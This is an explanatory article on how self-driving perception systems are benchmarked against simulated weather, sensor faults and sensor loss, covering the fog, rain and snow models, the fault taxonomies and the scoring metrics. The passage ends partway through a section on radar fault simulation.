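# Testing self-driving systems with injected sensor faults, spoofing and bad weather

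## What driving systems sense, what goes wrong and how benchmarks score it

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in place of a human driver. Its sensors supply nearly all its information about the road, the objects on it and their speed. Fog, a loose cable, radio noise or an attacker can make a sensor's output misrepresent the scene. Any such condition is called a perception anomaly. To test how anomalies affect a system, researchers deliberately damage recorded or simulated driving data and measure how much worse the system performs. An artificial change to the data that imitates an anomaly is called a corruption.

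Researchers work with artificially damaged sensor data mainly because real examples are expensive to record. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the cost of collecting large noisy datasets on real roads as prohibitive, and *S2R-Bench* (2025) notes that existing datasets contain few examples of the sensor anomalies caused by bad weather and poor roads. Artificial damage is cheap to produce and repeatable, but it is harder to establish how well a score on such data predicts the behaviour of a car whose sensor really fails. That depends on what the sensors measure, what the software does with the data and what the score counts.

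### From sensor to planned path

A camera focuses light through a lens onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, and an image processor turns the raw readings into an image. The image has enough colour and detail to show whether a traffic light is red, but it is flat, so software must estimate distance from geometry. Glare, darkness and bad weather degrade the image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) adds internal causes such as lens damage, dead pixels and errors in the image processor.

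Most LiDARs send out laser pulses and time their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse left has travelled 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. Each scan returns a set of 3D points called a point cloud. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset that much of this research relies on, contains scans from a 32-beam LiDAR that spins 20 times a second and returns up to 1.4 million points a second, each accurate to about two centimetres. Point clouds locate objects precisely but carry no colour, and they are sparse. Fog and rain scatter the pulses, and some surfaces absorb them.

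Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures an object's speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes. Caesar and colleagues estimate that radar reaches 200 to 300 metres, compared with 50 to 150 for LiDAR. Darkness and bad weather have little effect on it. But its returns are even sparser than LiDAR's and locate objects less precisely, and waves that bounce off several surfaces can produce ghost targets.

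A car that carries all three sensors has some redundancy because they fail under different conditions, but its software still has to use that redundancy well. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensor data can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

Driving software comes in several designs. *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment* (Watanabe and Wolf, 2018) describes a modular design with separate layers for perception, decision-making and action. The perception layer turns raw data into usable information, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The decision layer chooses a path, and the action layer follows it using the steering and brakes. A tester can inspect the object list before it reaches the decision layer and see, for example, that a cyclist hidden by fog is missing.

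An end-to-end planner is a single learned model that turns sensor data into a planned path, usually a series of positions for the next few seconds. It doesn't have to produce a list of objects, so the effect of a sensor fault may show only in the path. Many planners also take in the ego state (the car's own speed, acceleration, position and heading), which corrupted camera images do not change. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a planner built on a model trained on images and text. Developers hope the general knowledge from that training will help with unusual scenes. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compares ten families of VLA under the same image corruptions and finds that accuracy on clean images does not predict robustness.

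### Four kinds of anomaly

Weather affects the light, laser pulses or radio waves travelling between an object and the sensor. *Robo3D*, a benchmark for LiDAR software (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), describes how water droplets in fog reflect part of each laser pulse back and weaken the rest. A car behind a lorry on a foggy motorway might receive many false points from the air in front of it and very few points from the lorry.

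Electromagnetic interference is unwanted electromagnetic energy, accidental or deliberate, that disturbs a sensor or its wiring. Watanabe and Wolf mention radio interference and electrical discharges, which can come from outside the vehicle or from other devices installed on it. Suppose a badly shielded device puts noise on the front camera's cable as the car nears a crossing. Stripes run across several frames, and the software loses track of a pedestrian.

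Data tampering means altering sensor data, messages or instructions after the sensor has produced them. Malicious software on the car's internal network might, for example, delete a stationary vehicle from the object list. Spoofing is similar, but the attacker feeds the sensor itself a false signal, so that it reports things that are not there or misses things that are. Researchers have used spoofing to add false points to a LiDAR's output, which could make a car on a motorway brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist.

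Sudden sensor loss occurs when a sensor's data stop, go blank or freeze without warning, perhaps because of a cut power line. A frozen image is a particular problem because it still looks valid. If the last frame showed a green traffic light, the software keeps receiving that image after the real light has turned red.

Other authors classify these problems differently. *RESBev* (2026) groups camera crashes and lost frames with fog and snow as "natural corruptions", separately from adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to the input that mislead a model. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, in which several act together. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, also sort by source, and stress that one symptom can have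 several sources. A blank image may come from a cut cable, a sheet of ice or an attack. Blanking the image in a benchmark is enough to test how the software reacts, but it doesn't measure how often each cause occurs on the road.

### Hazards with and without a fault

Safety engineers need to know what caused a problem because different standards cover different causes. ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the part stops behaving as intended.

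If a front camera has a loose connector, the connector is the fault. The image freezes and no longer matches the road, which is the error. The camera's failure is that it has stopped delivering current pictures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) counts a component's failure as a fault in the larger system, so the sequence starts again one level up. The frozen camera leaves a pedestrian out of the object list, and the car does not brake. Whether that is a hazard depends on the surroundings, since the same failure causes no harm on an empty road.

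Faults also differ in how long they last. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of automated-driving terms, distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. Intermittent faults come and go, and may mean that a component is close to breaking down. A test that blanks a camera for a whole recording imitates only permanent faults.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise when a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes a functional insufficiency, meaning that the designers specified too little or the technology cannot do enough. The standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Smoke that confuses a robotaxi's software looks like a similar case. *Zoox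 issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reported one such recall in July 2026.

The four kinds of anomaly fall under several standards. ISO 26262 covers a camera with a broken circuit, and ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard, covers attacks. ISO lists weather and electromagnetic interference under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and it also lists more specific standards for interference.

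ISO 21448 also uses the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A car that isn't designed for dense fog has done well if it detects the fog and stops safely, even if its object detector has nearly stopped finding objects, but a detection benchmark doesn't count the safe stop in its score.

### The benchmark recipe

Most of these benchmarks follow a recipe that goes back to ImageNet-C, a test of image classifiers on damaged pictures. It has four steps:

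1. Take an annotated recording, in which people have marked the objects with 3D boxes and classes.
2. Run a program over the sensor data that imitates an anomaly, at several severity levels, which are numbered steps that set how strongly the corruption applies.
3. Keep the original labels.
4. Run an already trained model on the damaged data and compare its score with its score on the undamaged data.

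Two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, appear often. KITTI, from 2012, has about 200,000 bounding boxes from 22 scenes in Karlsruhe, with no night or rain. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, and labelled at two frames per second. About 19% of its labelled frames show rain and 12% show night, so a "clean" score on nuScenes is a score on undamaged data, which includes some bad weather.

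Corrupting existing recordings can produce a large test set without any new driving. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). Kong and colleagues applied eight types of corruption to each frame at three severity levels (light, moderate and heavy), which produced 144,456 damaged point clouds.

One of the corruptions in *Robo3D* imitates the weak laser echo from dark vehicles by deleting some of the points that fall on vehicles and bicycles. Kong and colleagues leave the labelled boxes unchanged because the objects would still be there, so a model that misses one gets a lower score. Since the scene is otherwise identical, any change in the score comes from the corruption. Comparing a real drive in sun with one in fog would not isolate the effect of the weather as well, because the scenes would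 differ in other ways too.

The drawback is that everything else in the recording stays the same too. The other drivers had clear air in front of them, but in real fog they would probably have slowed down and switched on their lights. Corruption benchmarks also cover only the anomalies that somebody has thought to program. Watanabe and Wolf complained that test examples in ordinary datasets are always high-quality, reliable and available, and corruption benchmarks remove those assumptions one effect at a time.

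### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recording, so the system's output does not change its later input. If a planner steers a metre to the left, the next frame still shows the view from the recorded car. Small errors therefore cannot build up into a crash, and the planner cannot recover from them. Open-loop tests suit object detectors, which do not steer, better than planners. Open-loop scores for planners usually measure how close the planned path is to the human driver's, or whether it would hit something.

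In a closed-loop test, the system drives, generally in a simulator, and its errors change what it receives next. If it brakes late, the car ahead is closer in the following frame. Such tests can count collisions directly, and many combine route completion and violations into a single driving score. Their weakness is that the sensor data is artificial. In 2018, Watanabe and Wolf knew of no way to measure how realistic a simulator is, and proposed testing perception on real recordings and decisions in simulation.

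### How the scores work

A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve.

The result depends on what counts as a match. KITTI requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap, by 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and bicycles. Caesar and colleagues found this too harsh on small objects, because a slight shift leaves a pedestrian's box with no overlap at all. nuScenes instead accepts a box if its centre lies within a distance *d* of the true centre on the ground. Mean average precision averages AP over the set of object classes *C*, of which there are ten, and the set of distances *D*, which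 are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D}\text{AP}_{c,d}$$

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes. It uses five average errors, *E*₁ to *E*₅, for position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,E_k)\bigr)\right]$$

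Two detectors from the nuScenes paper show the difference. PointPillars, which uses LiDAR, and MonoDIS, which uses camera images, have almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%) but different NDS (45.3% and 38.4%). Most of the gap comes from velocity, where the average error is 0.32 metres per second for PointPillars and 1.55 for MonoDIS. The formula caps each error at 1, so MonoDIS already scores zero for velocity, and a corruption that doubled its velocity error would not lower that part of the score.

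To express the effect of a corruption, let *S* be either score. Then

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{resilience rate} = \frac{S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

and the two always add up to 1. Song and colleagues give the relative drop under the name relative corruption error. Kong and colleagues calculate a resilience rate for each corruption type from the average score over its three severity levels, and then average over the types. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) does the same with NDS as the score.

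An invented example shows how to read these figures:

| | Clean score | Corrupted score | Relative drop | Resilience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 49 | 30% | 0.70 |
| Model B | 60 | 45 | 25% | 0.75 |

Model B has the higher resilience rate, but Model A still detects more on the damaged data (49 against 45). For a car already in fog, those scores are the more useful comparison. The resilience rate is better for measuring how much a model's performance depends on good input.

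Another common measure, the corruption error, would reverse the ranking. It divides a model's distance from a perfect score by that of a chosen reference model, and lower is better. With B as the reference, A gets (100 − 49) / (100 − 45), or about 0.93, and so counts as more robust than B. Kong and colleagues found a similar disagreement across 34 real LiDAR models. Models with better clean scores often had lower corruption errors, while their resilience rates stayed flat or fell.

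An average over corruption types can hide a near-total failure on one of them. A model with a resilience rate of 0.85 on seven corruptions and 0.05 on the eighth has a mean of 0.75, the same as a model that keeps three quarters of its performance on all eight. If the eighth corruption is the loss of the front camera, the first model loses almost all its performance whenever that camera fails.

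## How weather is simulated on recorded images and LiDAR scans

A program can add fog to a clear-weather recording by calculating what the sensors would have recorded on the same street in fog. The calculation differs between sensors because a camera receives daylight that has crossed the fog once, while a LiDAR receives its own laser light after it has travelled out and back. Some programs instead overlay a hazy pattern on the image without modeling the physics. A benchmark may label either result "fog", so the meaning of a fog score depends on the method used.

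### Fog in a camera image

Fog changes a picture in two ways. Droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, which dims the object, and they scatter daylight towards the camera, which adds a grey veil. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard equation for this to add fog to Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street images, and produced 20,550 foggy versions:

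$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t)$$

*J* is a pixel's brightness in the clear image and *I* its brightness in fog. *A*, the atmospheric light, is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. In uniform fog, every metre of air removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so transmission falls exponentially with the distance *d*:

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

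The attenuation coefficient *β* sets the thickness of the fog. It is calculated from the visibility *V*, which meteorologists define as the distance at which *t* has fallen to 5%. Solving exp(−*βV*) = 0.05 gives *β* = 2.996/*V*. Fog is defined as visibility below one kilometre.

Subtracting *A* from both sides of the first equation gives *I* − *A* = (*J* − *A*)*t*, so the contrast between an object and the surrounding fog is multiplied by *t*. If visibility is 100 metres, *β* is about 0.03 per metre, and the transmission *t* for a car 50 metres away is exp(−1.5), or 22%. If the car's brightness is 0.2 and the fog's is 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, the car appears in the foggy image at about 0.67, which reduces the difference between them from 0.6 to 0.13.

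The program needs a distance for every pixel because neighbouring pixels can show things at very different distances. In the same fog, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast and a house 80 metres away keeps 9%. If the distance map puts the pedestrian's edge in the wrong place, part of the pedestrian disappears into the fog or a strip of the house around them stays clear.

An ordinary photograph doesn't record distances, so Sakaridis and colleagues estimated them from pairs of images taken by two side-by-side cameras. The estimates had large holes and errors. To repair them, the team divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough good measurements. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch that looked similar.

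LiDAR measures distance directly, but its points are sparse and it gets no echo from the sky. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) tried a program that fills the gaps between LiDAR points, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. At a visibility of 100 metres, a sky at that distance would keep about a quarter of its clear-weather colour. They switched to a model that estimates distance from a single image. Its typical error on KITTI was 3.9 metres, compared with 1.9 for the gap-filling program, but it put the sky more than two kilometres away, where the fog hides it completely. The larger error has little effect on the simulated fog, since an error of 4 metres for a car 50 metres away changes its transmission from 22% to between 20% and 25%.

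Mohamed and Huang also corrected the fog's colour. If a program takes *A* from a clear sky, the fog comes out blue. Real fog droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally, and in more than 2,000 daytime fog photographs the average red, green and blue values were nearly the same. Their program, Clear2Fog, therefore makes the fog grey and keeps its brightness within the range found in those photographs. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established method 93% of the time. This preference doesn't guarantee that the simulated fog affects a detector as real fog would.

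The equation assumes that the fog is uniform and *A* is the same everywhere. Sakaridis and colleagues note that a constant *A* is generally valid only in daytime. At night, headlights and street lamps light some parts of the fog and leave others dark. Real fog also drifts in banks, so its density varies. Mohamed and Huang describe other methods that vary the density with random noise or with height above the ground, but their own training sets use a single visibility for each scene, from 50 to 300 metres.

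### Overlays that ignore distance

ImageNet-C, the test of image classifiers described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), uses a much simpler kind of fog. Its program draws a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random textures, and blends it into the picture. This method doesn't need the distances to objects in the scene, so it works on any photograph. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) extended this kind of test to street scenes with a corrupted version of Cityscapes.

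Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, object that such changes apply uniformly across an image and so produce images unlikely to occur in the real world. Their fog uses the distance equation. They adjusted its strength so that, at each severity level, the foggy images were on average as similar to the originals as ImageNet-C's were, by a standard measure of image similarity. The two kinds of fog therefore degrade images by about the same amount overall, but they affect different parts of the image.

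A uniform haze that removes half the contrast hides a lorry 5 metres ahead as much as one 80 metres ahead. In real fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the near lorry would keep 86% of its contrast and the far one 9%. A uniform overlay can therefore make a detector look worse than it is at close range and better than it is at long range. ImageNet-C's fog pattern is also different for each image, so if a tester applies it to video frame by frame, the patches of fog change abruptly between frames in a way that real fog does not. This could affect software that compares successive frames.

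### Fog in a LiDAR scan

*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) derives a method that treats each point in a clear-weather scan as the strongest echo of one laser pulse and calculates how fog would have changed that echo. Several later benchmarks reuse this method, including the one by Kong and colleagues.

In clear air, the power returned by an object at distance *R*₀ is proportional to its reflectivity *ρ* and falls with the square of the distance. Fog weakens the pulse by exp(−*βR*₀) on the way out and by the same factor on the way back, so the object's echo becomes

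$$P_{\text{object}} = e^{-2\beta R_0}\,P_{\text{clear}}$$

The droplets also produce an echo of their own. Those at distance *r* contribute an amount proportional to

$$b\,\xi(r)\,\frac{e^{-2\beta r}}{r^2}, \qquad r < R_0$$

where *b* is the backscatter coefficient, which describes how strongly the fog reflects light back towards the sensor. The factor *ξ*(*r*) is zero right in front of the sensor, where the laser beam and the receiver's field of view do not yet overlap, and rises to 1 within about two metres. Fog beyond *R*₀ contributes nothing because the object blocks the beam.

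A 20-nanosecond pulse is about 6 metres long, so the receiver collects light from a whole stretch of fog at once. The program adds up this light over the length of the pulse. The sum has no exact formula, so the program calculates it numerically every 10 centimetres along the beam and finds the peak, which lies close to the sensor.

The program then compares the object's echo with the fog's. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays where it was, with a lower intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves along the beam to the distance of the fog's peak. The program multiplies that distance by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, because otherwise the false points would form a perfect circle around the car.

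For a visibility of 100 metres, the two transmission formulas give these values:

| Distance to object | Image contrast left | LiDAR echo left, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its image contrast but returns only 5% of its clear-air LiDAR power, because the laser light crosses the fog twice.

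The model reproduces a pattern that Hahner and colleagues saw in real scans. On one foggy road, false points appeared on the side with open space behind the guardrail but not on the side with a hill, because the hill was close enough to return a stronger echo than the fog.

The method is also unrealistic in some ways. Hahner and colleagues gave every point the same reflectivity, choosing a value that made the intensities resemble those in real foggy scans. The program estimates the strength of each pulse from the recorded intensity, so a brighter point also gets a stronger fog echo, and the intensity cancels out when the two are compared. Whether a point moves therefore depends only on its distance and the fog. A reflective road sign and a dark coat at the same distance are treated the same, though a real sign would remain visible for longer. The program also changes only points already in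 the scan, so a beam that hit nothing in clear air cannot return a false point, though it could in real fog.

Nor does this rule ever delete a point. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, include a fog model that does. It removes a point if the returned power falls below the weakest signal the sensor can detect. They set that limit at the power from a surface of 90% reflectivity at the sensor's maximum range, so the point survives only if

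$$\frac{\rho\,e^{-2\beta R_0}}{R_0^2} \;\ge\; \frac{0.9}{R_{\max}^2}$$

For a LiDAR with a maximum range of 120 metres, a surface 50 metres away in the example fog would need a reflectivity of about 3.1 to be detected. Even a perfectly white surface has a reflectivity of 1, so the car vanishes from the scan. In the model by Hahner and colleagues, the car would remain as faint points or turn into false points near the sensor. The fog version of LISA adds no false points. A detector that ignores clutter but needs many points per object could therefore do well in the Hahner model's fog and badly in LISA's.

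### Snow, rain and wet roads in a LiDAR scan

Fog droplets are so small and numerous that a model can treat them as a continuous medium, but a single snowflake can block a large part of a laser beam. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) therefore simulates individual flakes as opaque spheres, placed at random around the sensor without overlapping. The snowfall rate determines their number and sizes. The program draws a new set of flakes for each of the LiDAR's laser layers.

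For each beam, the program finds the flakes in its path and calculates how much of the beam's width each one covers. The beam in the experiments spreads by 0.003 radians, so a 5-millimetre flake covers a third of its width at 5 metres but only a thirtieth at 50 metres. Each flake returns an echo proportional to the share it covers and to the inverse square of its distance, and the object behind receives whatever light is left. The program adds the echoes and reports the highest peak. If that peak comes from a flake, a false point at the flake replaces the object's point. Otherwise the object's point stays but loses intensity according to how much of the beam the flakes cover.

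This model simulates only falling snow. Surfaces keep their positions from the clear recording, so no snow settles on the road or on parked cars. The model also spreads the flakes evenly, so it doesn't reproduce the cloud of snow that a lorry throws up on a snowy motorway.

LISA handles rain and snow with a mixture of averages and random draws. It uses the distribution of drop sizes to calculate how much all the drops together weaken the beam. It then places the larger drops at random, since only these are likely to reflect enough light to be mistaken for an object. More of them lie far from the sensor, where the beam is wider. Random sampling of this kind is known as a Monte Carlo method. Each point has three possible outcomes:

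- If neither the object nor any drop returns a detectable echo, the point is lost.
- If a drop returns more power than the object, the point moves to the drop.
- In the remaining cases the point stays, with a lower intensity and a small random error in distance that grows as the signal weakens.

Kilic and colleagues checked the averaging step against an older formula for rain, which agrees with measurements to within 25%. At a rain rate of 30 millimetres an hour, that formula gives a loss of about 12.8 decibels per kilometre. A car 50 metres away would return about 74% of the power it returns in clear air, compared with 5% in the fog example. Even heavy rain therefore weakens the signal fairly mildly, and much of its effect on a scan may come from individual drops and wet surfaces.

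LISA models drops as spheres and the laser pulse as infinitely short, so it misses cases in which several drops close together return a combined echo stronger than the object's. Hahner and colleagues also criticise its snow simulation for weakening every point according to distance, even where no flake crosses the beam.

Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared LISA-style snow with real snowy scans from Canada and found that the simulation failed to reproduce the loss of intensity. Part of the difference could arise because they added the simulated snow to computer-generated scans. They instead trained a neural network to learn intensities from real bad weather, with a penalty for departing too far from the attenuation formula. The training data were 5,000 simulated and 5,000 real frames for each type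 of weather. The network can learn effects that nobody has written an equation for, but it needs recordings of each type of weather. The physical formula also used a single precipitation rate, 30 millimetres an hour.

Wet roads need a separate model. A film of water reflects some of the laser light forward, away from the car, so the road returns a weaker echo. Hahner and colleagues found that wetness was the main cause of missing road points in the real recordings they examined for their snowfall work. Their program finds the ground in the scan, then uses the laws of refraction and reflection to calculate how much light gets through the water, reflects off the asphalt and returns to the sensor. It sets each point's intensity to a mixture of the dry and wet values. With the road texture set to a depth of 1.2 millimetres, 0.6 millimetres of water gives an equal mixture, and 1.2 millimetres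 makes the surface fully wet. The program deletes points whose intensity drops below the sensor's noise level.

The wet-road model changes only the ground, so cars and walls still reflect light as if they were dry. Benchmarks differ in how they combine the effects. Kong and colleagues list wet ground and snow as separate corruptions, although the two often occur together. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization* (2024), which tests how well a car tracks its own position, combines LISA with the wet-road model to make its rain and snow more realistic.

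### Rain and glare in a camera image

Most raindrops are too small to see individually in a picture. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) calculated that only 1.24% of drops would cover a pixel or more with KITTI's camera in rain of 50 millimetres an hour. Their method therefore has two layers. It extends the one in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019).

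The first layer treats distant raindrops as a thin fog that thickens with distance. In rain falling at 30 millimetres an hour, its formula lets through about 86% of the light from a car 50 metres away, close to the LiDAR formula's result for a one-way trip.

The second layer adds visible streaks. A particle simulator calculates the position of each drop larger than a millimetre and how far it falls while the shutter is open. For each drop, the program picks a streak from a library of 20, each with 10 patterns of wobble, and stretches it to fit the drop's path. It also estimates the light around the drop, because a raindrop, like a wide-angle lens, gathers light from a field of about 165 degrees, much of it outside the picture. Finally, the program blurs streaks that would be out of focus and restores the image's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

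The rain rate can range from a drizzle to more than 200 millimetres an hour. Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that the physical model omits wet surfaces, reflections and clouds, so the images may show rain falling on a dry, sunlit street. They also tested a hybrid in which an image generator first makes the scene look wet and overcast, and the program then adds the rain streaks. The hybrid looks more complete, but the tester has less control over what the generator changes.

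Glare has received less attention. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, found very little work on strong light, despite its severe effects. It gives the example of sun glare on a wet road, which can make lane markings invisible. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists other sources of glare, including oncoming headlights and light reflected off snow or ice.

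Benchmarks often simulate sun glare by brightening the whole image. *MultiCorrupt*, a benchmark for detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds a fixed amount of brightness to the camera images at each of three severity levels. This imitates overexposure, but real glare is concentrated in part of the image. A low sun straight ahead may hide one traffic light and leave the rest readable.

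*ISETHDR* (2024) models the optics of flare in more detail. Some flare comes from light scattered by dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening, and some comes from light bouncing between glass surfaces inside the lens. Modern coatings reflect less than 1% of the light, and bouncing light must reflect at least twice to reach the sensor, so typically less than one part in 10,000 gets there. That can still be enough to cover a dark area when the sun or a headlight is in view. The method works on computer-generated scenes that contain the true brightness of each light source. An ordinary recording is harder to use because the sun's pixels are at their maximum value, and the file doesn't show how much brighter the sun was.

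### Making the camera and LiDAR agree

When a car has both a camera and LiDAR, the simulated weather should be the same in the images and the scans. If the images show dense fog but the point cloud is almost clear, software that combines them can rely on the LiDAR more than it could in real fog.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies the same severity level to both sensors. This works only if the two scales describe the same physical conditions. Level 2 of an image overlay has no visibility in metres, so it cannot be matched directly to level 2 of a LiDAR model. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead convert the LiDAR fog settings into image fog settings, with approximate visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres. Clear2Fog also sets the fog for both sensors from one visibility value.

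*MultiCorrupt* sets its three snow levels at approximately 5, 35 and 70 millimetres an hour, while Hahner and colleagues give a typical snowfall range of 0 to 2.5. If both measure the rate in the same way, even the mildest level in *MultiCorrupt* is twice the top of that range. A low score at its highest level would then be little evidence of how a system performs on an ordinary winter day.

A mismatch can also arise when the original recording already contains bad weather. nuScenes, for example, includes rainy scenes, so a program that adds snow or fog to the whole dataset produces some frames with two kinds of weather. To avoid this, *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) uses KITTI, and Mohamed and Huang kept only clear daytime scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo.

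### Spray, wet lenses and other drivers

These models of fog, falling snow and rain all place the weather in the air, but some of the worst effects occur on the sensor itself. A drop on a lens stays in the picture for many frames and distorts everything behind it, unlike a streak of rain that vanishes in the next frame. ImageNet-C includes frost on a lens or window, drawn as an overlay. Tremblay and colleagues mention separate work on drops on windscreens, but they simulate rain only between the camera and the scene.

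Spray from other vehicles is missing too. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) used a machine to produce repeatable spray in front of real sensors. The spray formed a plume of false points in the LiDAR scans, which led detectors to report ghost objects. One LiDAR lost 96% of its points in a stationary test because it had no rotating housing to throw off the water, and a thin film covered its optics. Radar was unaffected. A weather model based only on the rain rate would omit spray, which depends on how much water is on the road and how the vehicles ahead are moving. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) generates spray particles as the vehicles drive, which is easier in a simulator because the program controls every vehicle.

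Mohamed and Huang point out that real fog also tends to reduce the number of vehicles and pedestrians on the street, but their foggy images keep all the original objects. Some of the unchanged labels may mark objects that neither a camera nor a LiDAR could detect, and a detector is still penalised for missing them. At a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 60 metres away keeps less than 3% of their image contrast and returns less than 0.1% of their clear-air LiDAR power.

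Simulated water changes how the road reflects light but not how well the tyres grip it. If the friction coefficient is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop on the dry road and 25 metres on the wet one, excluding reaction time. The human driver in the recording chose a speed and following distance for the dry road. If an open-loop test scores a planner by how closely it follows that driver, a planner that slows down for the simulated rain scores worse than one that does not.

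## How sensor faults and sudden sensor loss are simulated

Weather simulators calculate what happens to light and laser pulses in the air. Faults inside a sensor are harder to calculate because they depend on circuits and built-in software that manufacturers often keep private. Most fault simulators therefore edit the finished image or point cloud to resemble a broken sensor's output, rather than simulating the breakdown itself. For example, they turn the whole image black to simulate a dead camera, or leave a gap in the scan to simulate a dead laser.

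### Five categories of fault

Possenti and colleagues apply their five fault categories to cameras, LiDAR and radar. For each fault, their taxonomy also lists the symptom and the affected part of the sensor. The last three columns of this table give the number of routines in the program that accompanies the taxonomy.

| Category | Origin | Example | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
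| Hardware | Wear, damage or electrical failure in the sensor | An ageing laser diode shortens a LiDAR's range | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Conditions outside the sensor | Dirt on a radar's cover weakens its signal | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Wrong values for the sensor's position, direction or optics | Vibration turns a camera on its mount | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Errors in the sensor's built-in software | A LiDAR loses packets of data, leaving a gap in the scan | 6 | 4 | 6 |
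| Synergistic | Several faults acting together | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which scatters the light | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The same condition can cause faults in two categories. Heat, for example, can cause a hardware fault by warping a sensor's housing or a calibration fault by gradually shifting its measurements. Late data counts as a software fault because the delay arises in the sensor's own software. The taxonomy excludes errors in how the driving software later interprets the data.

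Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, and environmental faults under ISO 21448. Synergistic faults can involve both standards. Possenti and colleagues derived the synergistic faults by combining entries from the other categories, so the inclusion of these faults in the taxonomy is not evidence that they are common on the road.

### The toolkit and its limits

The accompanying toolkit has 94 routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Each adds a fault to a recording from Boreas, a dataset of drives in different seasons. The dataset's camera and LiDAR record 10 frames a second, and its radar records 4.

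Most faults have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. A few routines use a physical formula. If a fraction *f* of a radar antenna's elements fail, the signal falls by

$$-20\log_{10}(1-f)\ \text{decibels}$$

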